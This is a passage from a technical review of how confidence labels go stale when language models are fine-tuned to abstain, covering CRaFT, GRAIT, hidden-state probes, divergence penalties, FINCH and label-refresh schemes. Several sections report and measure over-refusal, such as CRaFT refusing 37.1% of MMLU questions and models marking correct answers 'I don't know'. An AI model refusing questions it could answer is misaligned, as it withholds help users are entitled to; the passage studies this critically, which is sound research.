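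The large gain on MMLU depends on the size of the rehearsal. LLaMA3-8B scored 27.2 without the filter, and with it 27.7 using 200 examples, 28.4 using 500, 34.0 using 1,000 and 31.2 using 1,629. The main results use 1,000, the best of the four sizes. On ARC-c, two of the four sizes gave no gain. The gains for LLaMA2-7B on TriviaQA were smaller but steadier, between 2.1 and 2.8 points at every size.

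By the published numbers, the filter also left too few unknown questions to fill the training set. A set of 5,000 MMLU questions with four unknown questions for every known one needs 4,000 unknown questions. Only low-scoring questions whose scores had not risen after the 1,000-example rehearsal could pass the filter, and for LLaMA3-8B that was at most 1,604 of 5,175. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they made up the difference. If the filtered set was smaller or repeated some questions, that could account for part of the change in score.

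### Over-refusal did not clearly fall

Zhu and colleagues conclude that CRaFT alleviates over-refusal. For LLaMA3-8B on MMLU, the separate rates make this hard to accept.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| Baseline | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| Certainty only | 57.5% | 15.3% | 27.2% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |

CRaFT's error rate was 12.0 points lower than the baseline's and its rate of correct answers was 10.6 points lower, while it refused more than twice as often. Its extra refusals prevented more errors than random refusals would have. If the baseline had refused the same number of extra questions at random, it would have lost about 17 points of correct answers and avoided only about 6 points of errors. CRaFT is the better choice for a user who thinks a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does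 good. But it probably refused more questions that it could have answered than the baseline did.

The drift filter had a similar effect in six of the eight comparisons, raising the score and the refusal rate but lowering the share of correct answers. In the other two, both with LLaMA2-7B, the score fell, but the model refused less and answered more questions correctly, as the theory of dynamic conflict predicts.

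The filter may therefore help for a different reason. The unknown questions that remain may be easier for the model to tell apart from the known ones, which would help it learn when to refuse. No experiment has separated this effect from that of removing stale labels.

A fair test would compare methods at the same refusal rate, because almost any model can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes such a comparison for three other models that were fine-tuned to abstain and could consult retrieved documents. One model's rate of correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. All three stayed on or near the trade-off between abstaining correctly and attempting answerable questions that other models had reached without such training.

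To find out whether stale labels cause over-refusal, a researcher would also need to know what the model would have answered when it refused. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) trained Llama 3.2-3B to give its answer first and then add an "I don't know" marker if it was unsure. The researchers could then count how many correct answers carried the marker.

With R-Tuning, the marker appeared on 50% of correct answers to general questions, 75% of those to medical questions and 44% of those to science questions. The researchers' own method reduced these figures to 11%, 22% and 4%. It samples five answers per question, adds the marker in training only if all five are wrong, and gives unfamiliar examples less weight, but it doesn't check for drift.

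Much of the improvement came from better grading. When the researchers computed the labels by exact matching instead of using a language model as judge, the marker appeared on 25%, 49% and 19% of correct answers. Exact matching rejects correct paraphrases, so some questions are wrongly labeled "I don't know" from the start. Over-refusal is therefore weak evidence of staleness, because this mislabeling can cause it too.

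### What later methods kept

Several of the same researchers dropped the rehearsal the following year in *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Their method selects refusal examples by their gradients, which give the direction in which each example would push the model's weights. It favors examples that push in the same direction as the average refusal example, then gives more weight to those that encourage refusal on unknown questions but not on known ones. The researchers acknowledge that the method treats training as static, so it doesn't address drift.

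On MMLU, GRAIT scored 36.4 for LLaMA3-8B, against 34.0 for CRaFT, but again with fewer correct answers, at 50.4%. Zhu and colleagues also repeated the TriviaQA comparison with LoRA instead of updating all the weights. CRaFT's score for LLaMA3-8B fell from 21.5 to 2.0, but the baseline also fell, from 18.8 to −0.5, so CRaFT's lead over it only shrank from 2.7 to 2.5 points. GRAIT scored 18.5 with LoRA.

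The analysis suggests another cause of over-refusal. Examples that pushed the model more strongly to refuse unknown questions also tended to push it more strongly to refuse known ones (correlation 0.886). Because both effects come from the same examples, some over-refusal would probably remain even if every label were up to date.

In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) filter questions by ambiguity instead of drift. They train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the model will answer correctly, and keep the 25% of questions farthest from the classifier's dividing line. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this method had a combined reliability score of 77.6, compared with 75.0 for R-Tuning. A simpler filter, which kept only questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, scored 76.2.

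Filters like these may remove some labels that would go stale, because a small drift in accuracy changes a known or unknown label only when the accuracy is already near the threshold. The ten-out-of-ten rule needs no rehearsal, so it is an obvious alternative to CRaFT, but An and colleagues did not compare the two. Neither filter would catch a question that goes from always wrong to always right.

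An and colleagues' scoring method would also hide stale labels. They label test questions as known or unknown by the original model's answers, as does *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), so refusing a question labeled unknown counts as correct even if the model has since learned the answer. Zhu and colleagues objected to such measures in the CRaFT paper because training changes which questions belong in each group. Their score avoids the problem by using only the overall rates of correct and wrong answers.

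Researchers disagree about using stored labels in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for good answers to its training questions. *TIAR* (2026) still labels a question "I don't know" before training if none of the model's sampled answers is correct. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that such labels can't reflect a model's changing ability, and instead judge each question from the current model's answers. *REIN* (2026) does the same with 16 answers per question. *KARL* and *REIN* replace the drift filter because they don't need to predict drift.

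CRaFT leaves labels that are too high unchanged, because it keeps known questions whatever their Δμ. Research on forgetting could help find these labels. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) sets out to forecast which of a model's correct answers will become wrong after an update on a single new example. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024), researchers made a table of how much each fine-tuning task made a model forget each older example. They then used patterns in the table to predict what a new task would make the model forget, much as a recommendation system predicts a viewer's ratings. A developer could use such forecasts to decide which known questions to relabel first.

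## Can the model be kept from changing, so that old labels stay true?

A developer can keep old confidence labels true by leaving the answering model unchanged and using a separate component to judge its answers. Methods that retrain the model can hold its average accuracy nearly constant, but its answers to individual questions still change. None of these methods can keep the labels true for facts the developer sets out to teach, because that training succeeds only if accuracy on those facts rises.

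Most of the experiments measure accuracy or calibration after training, so we can only infer how many labels went stale. One study also tracked changes question by question, which comes closer to counting stale labels directly.

### Leaving the answering model alone

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Training a probe doesn't change the model's weights. Given the same prompt and sampling settings, the model answers just as it did when the developer graded it, so c1 equals c0.

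Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained such a probe on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The probe reads the hidden state after the model finishes reasoning and just before it answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, with calibration measured by expected calibration error (ECE).

| Test | Model's accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the probe |
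|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NaturalQuestions | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The main drawback of a probe is that it needs the model's hidden states, so a customer who receives only text from a commercial model can't use one. A probe is also specific to one version of the model, and a later update could change the hidden states it uses.

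Keeping the model unchanged doesn't guarantee accurate confidence either. On some questions in a multiple-choice exam, Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options. A probe trained for that exam gave those answers an average confidence of 67%, although the model was right only 4% of the time. On a set of mathematics problems, the trivia probe still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398. Its confidence levels had been fitted to trivia, where the model was right 73% of the time, but the model solved 94% of the mathematics problems.

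Earlier work was less favorable to probes. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained a probe, a small neural network, on the last layer of six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The probe beat simpler methods on multiple-choice questions, but when the models had to write their own answers, it did worse than a method that also adjusted the layers below. The probe's position may explain part of the disagreement. Xi and colleagues got the best results about 60% of the way through the network, and their probes did worse on unfamiliar datasets when placed nearer the last layer. But the two studies also used different models and questions, so comparing them can't show whether position made the difference.

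The method that did better in the study by Kapoor and colleagues uses a LoRA adapter that software can switch on and off. The original model answers the question with the adapter off. The software then switches the adapter on, shows the model the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. The probability of "yes" is used as the confidence. Training the adapter can't change the answers, because the adapter is off while the model answers.

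Each answer now needs a second pass through the model with different weights, and Kapoor and colleagues would prefer a single model that does both jobs without switching weights. The method needs fairly few labels, since training on 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000.

These labels belong to answers rather than questions, so they stay true even if the answering model later changes. The judge may remain useful too. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, once trained, was often better than LLaMA-2 7B at separating LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones. If a judge can rank the answers of a different model, it can probably rank those of an updated version of the same model.

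Keeping the judge unchanged requires the developer to keep its original weights and show it only the text of each new answer. Moving an old adapter onto an updated model is riskier, as Fu and colleagues' experiment with frozen judgment matrices showed. Keeping a second model avoids that risk but takes much more memory. The judge's confidence could still become miscalibrated if the new model makes different kinds of mistakes, even if the judge still ranks answers well.

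### Penalizing changes to the answers

If the same weights must produce both the answer and the confidence, a developer can add a penalty to the training loss that grows as the model's predictions move away from the original ones. Kapoor and colleagues used this kind of penalty, called a regularizer, when they trained their adapters. Their loss for one example has the form

loss = −log q(C | Q, Â) + κ × JSD(p, q).

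Here Q is the question, Â is the model's proposed answer and C is its grade, "yes" or "no". The first term is small when the trained model q assigns a high probability to the right grade. The second term measures how far q's predictions for the words of the target answer have moved from those of the original model p. The constant κ sets the weight of the second term.

The usual measure of such movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), summed over the possible outputs, where p is the original model's distribution and q is the trained model's. It isn't symmetric, so a developer has to choose a direction. The forward direction, KL(p‖q), becomes very large if the trained model stops giving an output that the original gave, so keeping it small pushes the trained model to spread its probability over everything the original might have said. The reverse direction,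 KL(q‖p), becomes very large if the trained model starts giving outputs that the original never gave, but it lets the model drop most of its old outputs and keep just one.

Kapoor and colleagues found that neither direction gave good enough results. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) instead, which compares both models with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

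They say they chose whatever produced the best confidence estimates in practice, and their explanation includes no scores for the two KL versions.

The Burkina Faso example shows why the direction matters for stale labels. The original model answers "Ouagadougou" 60% of the time, "Bamako" 30% and "Niamey" 10%. Suppose training either makes it always answer "Ouagadougou" or replaces half of its answers, right and wrong alike, with "Bobo-Dioulasso", which it never gave before.

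| Change | Accuracy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Ouagadougou" | 60% → 100% | infinite | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Half become "Bobo-Dioulasso" | 60% → 30% | 0.69 | infinite | 0.22 |

A real language model gives every answer some probability, so an "infinite" KL would be a large finite number in practice. Both changes make the 60% label stale. Each direction of KL penalizes one change far more than the other, while JSD penalizes both about equally.

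JSD also limits how stale a label can become. Accuracy can't change by more than the total probability that moves from some answers to others, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality bounds that amount. For JSD it gives

(c0 − c1)² ≤ 2 × JSD.

The left side is the staleness term in the Brier score. To guarantee that a label is off by at most 10 points, the JSD on the label's question would have to stay at or below 0.005. This holds only when the JSD compares the probabilities of complete answers to that question. The penalty used by Kapoor and colleagues covers only the words of a single target answer to each training question, so it doesn't provide this guarantee for other questions.

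A penalty on divergence also penalizes changes that don't affect the label. If the model went from giving the wrong answers "Bamako" 30% of the time and "Niamey" 10% to the reverse, it would incur a penalty even though its accuracy and its label stayed the same. And if the developer applied the penalty to questions about new facts, it would hinder the learning the developer wants.

Averaged over the six models, the penalty reduced ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%. The penalty clearly improved calibration, but these scores don't measure whether it kept the answers the same. Kapoor and colleagues took the answers from the original model and only the confidence from the adapted one. They left using one model for both to future work, and warned that it would be hard to train because "the correctness labels evolve during training".

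### Rewriting only the confidence number

Another way to limit drift is to train the model on text it wrote itself, with only the confidence changed. The answers and reasoning are already typical of the model, so training on them should do little to change its answers. Xi and colleagues used this approach to train the model to state the probe's estimate in words, so that users would no longer need the hidden states.

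The researchers sampled 20 responses to each of 15,000 trivia questions and scored every response with a probe. They then replaced each confidence number in the response, including those in the reasoning, with the probe's score. In one example, the model was asked which UK city was first to be a European City of Culture, and it wrongly answered "York" with 85% confidence. The probe's score was 66%, so the training text kept "York" but changed the confidence to 66% throughout. Another language model checked that the wording still suited the new number, since "definitely" next to 35% would teach the model to contradict itself. They then fine-tuned all of the model's weights on 10,000 of the responses.

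The main version starts from the base checkpoint, the model before its developer trained it to follow instructions and reason. The responses and the probe's scores come from the later reasoning model, so the labels describe a different model from the one being trained. Xi and colleagues also ran one version that starts from the reasoning model and another that starts from the base checkpoint but keeps the original confidence numbers. The table shows the accuracy of each.

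| Model and test | Original | From the reasoning model, probe scores | From the base checkpoint, probe scores | From the base checkpoint, original numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 72.9% | 72.9% | 74.9% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, three other tests | 25.8% | 25.8% | 27.9% | 28.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 66.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | – |
| Ministral-3-8B, three other tests | 21.3% | 20.6% | 23.2% | – |

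The last two columns differ by only 0.2 points, so changing the confidence numbers had almost no effect on Qwen's average accuracy. The Gemma study had no such control. With Qwen, the small rise in accuracy comes from starting at the base checkpoint.

Some questions changed in ways the averages don't show. For 1,000 trivia questions, Xi and colleagues counted how many of ten responses mentioned the correct answer somewhere in the reasoning. They then grouped the questions by whether all, some or none of the responses mentioned it. Between the original Qwen model and the version trained from the base checkpoint, 74 questions moved to a higher group and 37 to a lower one. For Ministral, 124 moved up and 78 moved down. Only one question in each model fell from ten mentions to none.

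About 11% of the questions changed group for Qwen and 20% for Ministral, even though average accuracy changed by only 2 or 3 points. These percentages are a rough measure of how many labels went stale, because an answer can appear in the reasoning without being the final answer, and a question can move from two mentions to eight without changing group. Some of the changes may also be sampling noise, since the researchers drew only ten responses per question from each model.

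Despite this movement, the trained model's confidence closely matched the accuracy of its new answers. Qwen's ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on trivia, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average over the other three tests. Xi and colleagues scored each trained model on its own current answers, so these figures avoid the flaw of scoring confidence against old labels. Some training labels may still have become stale, but any staleness was evidently too small or too scattered to harm calibration much on these tests.

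The probe scored only the original model's answers, and the researchers report no test of it on the trained model, so it is unknown whether the probe remained valid. Training all the weights could have changed the hidden states enough to make its scores unreliable. A developer who wanted to label new answers from the trained model would need to check the probe first, and perhaps train a new one.

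Training the model to state its confidence in words also made that confidence somewhat less accurate than the original probe's. On the three tests other than TriviaQA, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.062 for Qwen, about half that of the trained model.

The version of Qwen trained from the reasoning model kept its average accuracy the same, but it was less well calibrated than the version trained from the base checkpoint. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on the other three tests was 0.135, compared with 0.113 for the base version. When drift is this small, other features of the training seem to matter more than keeping the model from changing.

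One such feature is how easily the model can learn the labels. Xi and colleagues compared probe scores with the usual labels, the share of sampled answers that are correct. As an estimate of Qwen's true accuracy on a question, the share correct in ten samples had a typical error of about 8 points, compared with about 19 for the average of ten probe scores. Yet the model trained on the more accurate labels had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the one trained on probe scores. Its ECE was 0.093 on trivia, roughly four times as high, and 0.227 elsewhere, roughly twice as high.

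The researchers suggest that the probe's scores depend on information in the model's hidden states, which the trained model can learn to use on new questions. Some of the variation in sampled accuracy isn't reflected in those states, so the model can only memorize it question by question. Models reproduced probe-based labels more closely than the usual ones, with a correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.86, which the researchers say is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. If they are right, even perfectly up-to-date labels may be poor training targets.

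A developer could interfere with the answers even less by training only on the confidence number at the end of the response. Xi and colleagues tested ConfTuner, an earlier method that does this with LoRA. Qwen's accuracy was 73.7% on trivia and an unchanged 25.8% elsewhere. But the final number no longer reliably matched the reasoning. Among responses that also stated a confidence in the reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% when the researchers rewrote both. In one typical response, the confidence in the reasoning was about 60%, but the final number was 20%.

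### Gentler training on new facts

When training is meant to teach facts, the model has to change, but a developer can try to protect what it already knew. Early stopping and removing unfamiliar facts from the training data both do this largely by teaching the model less. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this trade-off with FINCH, a method that changes only the size of each training step.

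Their argument starts from a bound on forgetting. The loss L is high when the model finds the current batch of training text hard to predict, and the learning rate η sets how far each step moves the weights. Under some smoothness assumptions, the increase in loss on old tasks after one step is at most

C₁η√L + C₂η²L,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. With a fixed learning rate, the bound is largest when the loss is high, usually at the start of training. This fits the early collapse that Zucchet and colleagues saw within the first hundred steps.

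FINCH keeps the main term constant by dividing a base learning rate by √L, where L is a running average of recent losses. It also sets an upper limit on the rate. If the average loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. The model still trains on every word, including the unfamiliar names and dates that some other methods skip or give less weight.

The proof bounds how much the probability of each old answer can change, so in principle it covers individual questions as well as averages. But the constants are unknown and the total bound grows with every step, so a developer can't use the bound to calculate how stale a particular label could be. The proof also assumes a simpler training algorithm than the one used in the experiments.

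Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. Before this training, the model correctly answered 53.5% of the multiple-choice test questions about them. STM, one of the methods they compared with FINCH, leaves out the words that are hardest for the model to predict. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy on new facts | Average change on four general tests | Change on TruthfulQA | Change in Brier score |
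|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| STM | 53.8% | +0.6 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | −2.6 | +9.1 |

FINCH taught the model as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, with almost no average loss on the general tests. STM also preserved old abilities, but it taught the model almost nothing. Using a small fixed learning rate gave 65.8% on the new facts and an average loss of 1.5 points. With Llama-3-8B, FINCH reached 84.3% on the new facts and lost 1.2 points on the general tests, while ordinary fine-tuning lost 9.0 points.

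The researchers report that FINCH reduced forgetting by 93% across two models and three kinds of task. They calculated this figure by adding up average changes, in which gains cancel losses. For Llama, a 2.2-point gain on one commonsense test partly offset a 4.2-point loss on another. The researchers measured drift only as test averages, which don't show how many confidence labels FINCH would keep accurate.

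The last column shows that preventing most forgetting doesn't preserve calibration. When the researchers asked the model to state its confidence on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the Brier score rose by 9.1 points although accuracy fell by only 2.6. If the model had stated one fixed confidence for every question, before and after fine-tuning, that fall in accuracy could have raised the Brier score by at most 2.6 points. Assuming both scores come from the same answers, the rest of the rise must reflect changes in stated confidence, or gains and losses on individual questions that cancel out in the average accuracy. Prashant and colleagues list the remaining calibration gap as an open problem.

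*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes self-distillation fine-tuning, which changes the training target instead of the step size. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given a worked example in its prompt. Another copy writes a response without the example and is trained to match the teacher's predictions for that response. Because the model trains on its own responses, its behavior should change less than if it trained on text from another source.

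That advantage may shrink when the facts are completely new. Prashant and colleagues say that related methods, which use a stronger model to score the learner's own responses, work poorly when the learner rarely produces the relevant text. For example, a model will hardly ever write a person's name unprompted if the name wasn't in its training data.

Training a model on its own output can also limit how widely it applies what it learns. A 2026 comparison of honesty training, posted on the online forum LessWrong, found that using the model's own errors preserved its factual reliability but transferred less to other tests of honesty. Honesty training differs from confidence training, but the result suggests that a developer who chooses data to keep a model stable should also test its confidence on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

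### Teaching the facts first

The simplest precaution is to finish teaching the model facts before computing any confidence labels. The developer fine-tunes the model on the new facts, computes labels by sampling and grading the updated model's answers, and only then trains its confidence. The labels then reflect both the new facts and any old answers the model has lost.

The evidence for this order is mostly indirect. Fu and colleagues' seven models, which learned facts before judgments, all ranked questions better at the end than at the start. The FINCH result also supports this order, because calibration worsened even when the model forgot little, so learning the facts after confidence training would probably have done similar damage to that training.

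Doing confidence training last removes only the drift caused by learning facts. The confidence training itself can still change the answers, as it did in the Gemma study. It is sensible to train on the model's own responses at this stage and change only the confidence numbers, since this left Qwen's average accuracy unchanged when training started from the same model. The developer should still ask a sample of the questions again, because Ministral dropped 2 points on trivia.

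The amount of work depends on how often the facts change. After each update, the developer has to sample and grade responses to the questions again, which took 300,000 responses per model in Xi and colleagues' experiment, and then repeat the confidence training. This is manageable for a model updated once a year, but burdensome for one that learns new company documents every week. Training the confidence in a removable adapter would help a little, because the developer could take it off before each new batch of facts and prevent its side effects from building up.

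## When does recomputing labels during training help?

Label refresh means recomputing confidence labels with the current version of the model, during training or between training rounds. It helps most when training has changed many of the model's answers, as happens when the model is taught new facts. When the answers have barely changed, a refresh mostly replaces one noisy estimate with another. If the labels come from the model's own majority vote instead of an answer key, refreshing them can make training collapse.

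An experiment with three successive fact updates comes closest to directly testing recomputed confidence labels. The other evidence is from models that learned to predict or explain their own behavior, or to solve mathematics problems, so any conclusions about confidence labels drawn from it are inferences.

### The refresh loop

A developer who refreshes labels repeats the original labeling recipe with each new version of the model:

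1. Sample several answers to every training question from the current model, using the prompt and settings that the finished model will use.
2. Grade the answers against the answer key. The share that is correct becomes the question's new label.
3. Replace both the old labels and the old answer texts in the training set.
4. Train the model on the new set for a fixed number of steps.
5. Label a random sample of the questions twice with the trained model. Stop if the labels from step 2 differ from the new ones no more than the two new sets differ from each other. Otherwise, return to step 1.

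The answer texts need replacing because training on them can cause drift. Suppose the model used to say that the capital of Burkina Faso is Bamako and has since stopped. Training on the old text, "Bamako. Confidence: 10%", would teach it to give that answer again. Training only on the words that state the confidence, as Jang and colleagues did, avoids teaching the old answer directly, but the model would still be learning to state its confidence in answers it no longer gives.

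Step 5 is the double-labeling test described earlier, which allows for sampling noise.

Refreshing the labels once for 10,000 questions, with ten samples each, takes 100,000 answers, each of which must be graded. At 20 words per answer, the model writes 2 million words, or 50 million if it writes out 500 words of reasoning each time. In batches of 32 questions, one pass through the training set takes 313 steps, so refreshing every 30 steps means ten refreshes and a million answers per pass. Labeling 500 questions twice takes only 10,000 answers, so a developer can check for drift often and refresh all the labels only when a check finds drift.

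Discarding the old answers can also make a label less accurate. Suppose accuracy on a question has risen from 45% to 55%. A label based on ten old answers has a typical error of 19 points, counting both drift and sampling error. Ten new answers reduce this to 16 points, but pooling all twenty reduces it to 12, because the benefit of a larger sample outweighs the error from the small drift. If accuracy has instead risen from 20% to 80%, pooling is worse, with a typical error of 31 points compared with 13 for the new answers alone.

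### Reusing old answers

A developer can also update a label without sampling any new answers, by giving each old answer a weight that reflects how likely the current model is to produce it. Statisticians call this importance sampling. For each stored answer aᵢ to question q, the weight is

wᵢ = p_new(aᵢ | q) ÷ p_old(aᵢ | q),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the labeling model and the current model assign to the answer. The new label is the weighted share of correct answers,

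Σ wᵢyᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose four of ten old answers were correct, so the label was 0.4, and training then made each correct answer 1.5 times as likely and each wrong answer 0.667 times as likely. The correct answers have a total weight of 4 × 1.5 = 6 and the wrong ones 6 × 0.667 = 4, so the label rises to 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.

The method takes little compute because the model only scores existing text, processing all the words of an answer at once instead of writing them one by one. The old grades also remain valid.

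Reweighting the old answers fails when none of them was correct. Every yᵢ is then zero, so the label stays at zero whatever the weights are. Suppose a model got a question wrong ten times out of ten, then learned the answer in fact training and is now right 90% of the time. If each of the old wrong answers is a tenth as likely as before, the new label is 0 ÷ (10 × 0.1) = 0. The low average weight is a useful warning that the model now mostly gives answers missing from the sample, but it can't show whether those answers are right.

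Likewise, if all ten old answers were correct, the label stays at 100% even if the model has forgotten the fact. Of the 2,000 trivia questions that Cacioli labeled, 84.6% had either no correct answers or ten, so reweighting could not have changed their labels. Fu and colleagues found no correct answer among 16 samples for 1,149 of 5,000 trivia questions, so even a larger sample leaves many labels stuck at zero, including those that fact training is most likely to make stale.

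When a question has one short answer with only one accepted wording, a developer can get around this by reading that answer's probability directly from the current model. This is harder when the answer has several accepted wordings or the model reasons before answering.

Long answers are also a problem for reweighting, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for its individual words, so small changes multiply. If each of 200 words becomes 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 52 times as likely and would outweigh dozens of others. Reweighting therefore suits short answers and small changes, provided the old sample contains both right and wrong answers.

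### Labels from every stage of fact training

Fu and colleagues found that when a model learns facts, its judgment of what it can answer doesn't keep up. To address this, they train two LoRA adapters, one for facts and one for judgment, and compute labels at several points during fact training.

To train the fact adapter, they sample 32 responses per question and correct only the answer in each wrong response. In their example, the model writes that it thinks the author of *Pride and Prejudice* was Charlotte Brontë, "because she wrote English classics", and they change the name to Jane Austen. They compute the training loss only on the answer. They save a series of checkpoints, or versions of the adapter, during training.

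Each checkpoint then answers the training questions. The label y is 1 if a checkpoint's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. To train the judgment adapter, they combine it with each frozen checkpoint in turn and ask the model whether it can answer the question. The loss is

L(φ) = average over questions q and checkpoints t of −log P(yₜ(q) | q, κₜ, φ),

where κₜ is the fact adapter at checkpoint t, φ is the judgment adapter, and P is the probability that the combined model gives to the right judgment, "yes" or "no". A probability of 0.9 for the right judgment costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30.

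Using several checkpoints discourages the model from memorizing one label per question. Suppose the model gets a question wrong at two checkpoints and right at the next two. If it gives the same judgment every time, its lowest possible average loss is 0.69, which it gets by assigning a probability of 0.5. If its judgment depends on internal differences between the checkpoints, it can change from "no" to "yes" and reduce the loss almost to zero.

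The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 held-out trivia questions. The illusion rate is again calculated over the wrong answers, and the omission rate over the correct ones.

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusion rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| After fact training | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After judgment training | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
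| After reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

Judgment training produced most of the improvement. On the 5,000 trained questions, it raised AUROC from 0.575 to 0.803 while accuracy stayed at about 97%. The AUROC gain is repeatable, since four runs with different random seeds scored between 0.770 and 0.790 on the held-out questions. Only one of those runs showed the 2-point rise in accuracy, and the other three ended between 66.5% and 67.0%, slightly below the original model.

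The comparison with other methods is less convincing. EliCal, the adapter from other researchers, scored 0.618 after the same fact training, but the version tested had received little training. The extensively trained version scored 0.810 on the original model, about the same as the full method's 0.809 after an update. In a replication on NaturalQuestions, the full method's AUROC was 0.647, compared with 0.629 for the original model and 0.585 after ordinary fact training.

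Labels computed at every checkpoint can still be stale. Fu and colleagues collect the labels before they add the judgment adapter, which can also change the model's answers. Their method therefore accounts for drift from learning facts but not from the confidence training.

### Three updates in a row

Fu and colleagues also split their 5,000 questions into three batches and taught the model one batch at a time. They froze one judgment adapter after the first update and retrained another after every update, using labels from that round's checkpoints. The frozen adapter's results are described earlier.

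| Update | Accuracy on the new batch | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, retrained | Illusion rate, frozen | Illusion rate, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% → 97.2% | 0.798 | 0.798 | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 67.6% → 93.8% | 0.776 | 0.800 | 68.8% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 63.1% → 93.8% | 0.754 | 0.797 | 75.2% | 19.5% |

Retraining kept AUROC at about 0.80 on the held-out questions, while the frozen adapter's AUROC fell by 0.044. This is the best evidence that recomputing labels helps after a model learns new facts. However, the retrained adapter also received more training and was trained on the updated model's internal states, so the difference can't be attributed to the new labels alone. A third adapter, trained for just as long on the updated model but with the old labels, would separate the effect of the labels from the other two.

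The retrained adapter's illusion rate more than halved between the first and second updates, although its AUROC barely changed. The model probably became more cautious about all questions, since it judged far fewer of its wrong answers to be right but ranked questions no better than before. More caution would also raise the omission rate, which the researchers don't report for this experiment.

A separate small study suggests that the threshold, the probability at which a "yes" counts, needs checking after each update. One trained judgment adapter kept its AUROC above 0.80 when combined with successive checkpoints, but it made more omissions near the original model and more illusions at later checkpoints. A developer could therefore keep the adapter for ranking questions and reset only the threshold, using a few hundred freshly graded questions.

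### Do the old checkpoints matter?

The experiments don't compare labels from all the checkpoints with an ordinary refresh, which would use labels from the final checkpoint alone. Fu and colleagues argue that the final labels would be unbalanced, because by then the model can answer nearly all the training questions. At 96.6% accuracy, about 170 of the 5,000 questions would be labeled "no", compared with about 1,600 for the original model.

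Cacioli's failed Gemma run also had almost no low-confidence labels to learn from. So early checkpoints may help mainly because they supply examples of questions the model can't answer, not because the sequence of labels teaches it to follow changes in its knowledge.

If so, a developer could balance the training set more simply by labeling questions that the fact training didn't cover, since the updated model still got about a third of the held-out questions wrong. All the labels would then describe the current model, and the developer wouldn't need to store or run old checkpoints.

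### When the model barely changes

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested recomputing labels periodically during training and recommended against it. Their task was to predict how likely an edit to a prompt was to change the model's answer, rather than to state confidence. Like confidence labels, their labels come from sampling the model before training, but they don't require an answer key.

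The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA and recomputed some of the labels every 30, 62 or 125 steps. They used two kinds of training text. One contained the model's sampled answers with and without the edit, followed by the label, and the other contained only the label. The table shows how well the models predicted changes in their answers on held-out examples.

| Training text and measure | No refresh | With refresh |
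|---|---|---|
| Answers and label, AUROC | 0.731 | 0.718 to 0.725 |
| Answers and label, mean squared error | 0.217 | 0.209 to 0.214 |
| Label only, AUROC | 0.667 | 0.633 to 0.693 |
| Label only, mean squared error | 0.290 | 0.223 to 0.281 |

Zeng and colleagues concluded that refreshing the labels added 25% to 60% to the training time without improving quality. They attribute this to how little the model's answers had changed after about 250 steps. That explanation is plausible for this experiment, because the training taught no new facts, but we can infer little from it about a model that has just learned thousands of them.

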